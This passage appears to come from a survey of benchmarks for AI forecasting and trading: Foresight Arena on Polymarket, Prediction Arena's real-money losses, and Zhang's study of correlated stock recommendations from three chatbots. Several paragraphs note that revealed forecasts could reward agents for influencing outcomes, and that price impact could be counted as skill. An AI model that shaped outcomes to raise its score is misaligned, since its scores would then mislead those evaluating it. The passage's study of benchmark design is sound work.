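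Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's Foresight Arena comes closest to a correction. AI agents forecast the outcomes of events on the prediction market Polymarket. They submit their forecasts in encoded form and reveal them only after a deadline, so they cannot copy one another. The benchmark compares each agent's Brier score with that of the market price at the deadline. But the agents reveal their forecasts before the outcomes are known. If traders then acted on the forecasts and changed an outcome, the agents would get the credit, as in the example with a market price of 50%. To remove the incentive to influence outcomes, the benchmark could keep a random selection of forecasts hidden until the events were over. The published results come from a simulation, and the survey listed live results as pending in August 2026.

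Some benchmarks instead measure trading profit, which depends on the size and timing of trades as well as on the forecasts. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov cite Prediction Arena, in which six AI models traded real money for 57 days. Each model lost 16% to 31% on one prediction market, while losses on another averaged 1.1%.

The choice of measure can change how skilled the same trades appear. *Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) recorded daily recommendations from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US-listed companies, mostly in technology, from February to November 2026. It also tested a policy that bought shares on a combined signal from the three models and sold them on a sell recommendation from DeepSeek.

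| | Scored call by call | Scored as a portfolio |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to the market | 0.69 | 1.63 |
| Abnormal return | Distinguishable from zero by one statistical method but not another | +51% a year, borderline significant |

The policy looks cautious when each call is scored separately and aggressive when the calls are traded as a portfolio. Call-by-call scoring treats each sell recommendation as a bet that the share will fall, which offsets some of the bets on rising prices. In the portfolio, a sale only closes an earlier purchase. The 51% gain is weak evidence of skill, because Zhang developed the policy on the same data and most of it came from two chipmakers, Micron and AMD.

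The three models also made almost the same mistakes. When all three gave a recommendation on the same share, they all said to buy about 96 to 97% of the time. The correlation between their errors was 0.96, so together they provided little more information than one independent adviser. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, whereas the majority of three independent models with the same accuracy would have been right 64.9% of the time. If such models had many followers, withholding one model's forecast would do little to keep the same advice out of the market. Comparing the models would also reveal little about their skill, since they would usually be right or wrong together.

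Zhang measured returns from the last closing price before each recommendation, and repeated the main estimates starting one trading day later as a check. Recommendations on a researcher's website are unlikely to move the price of a company as large as Nvidia, so the earlier start should add little price impact to the measured returns. If a chatbot gave the same recommendations to millions of investors, measuring from the earlier price would count its influence on prices as skill.
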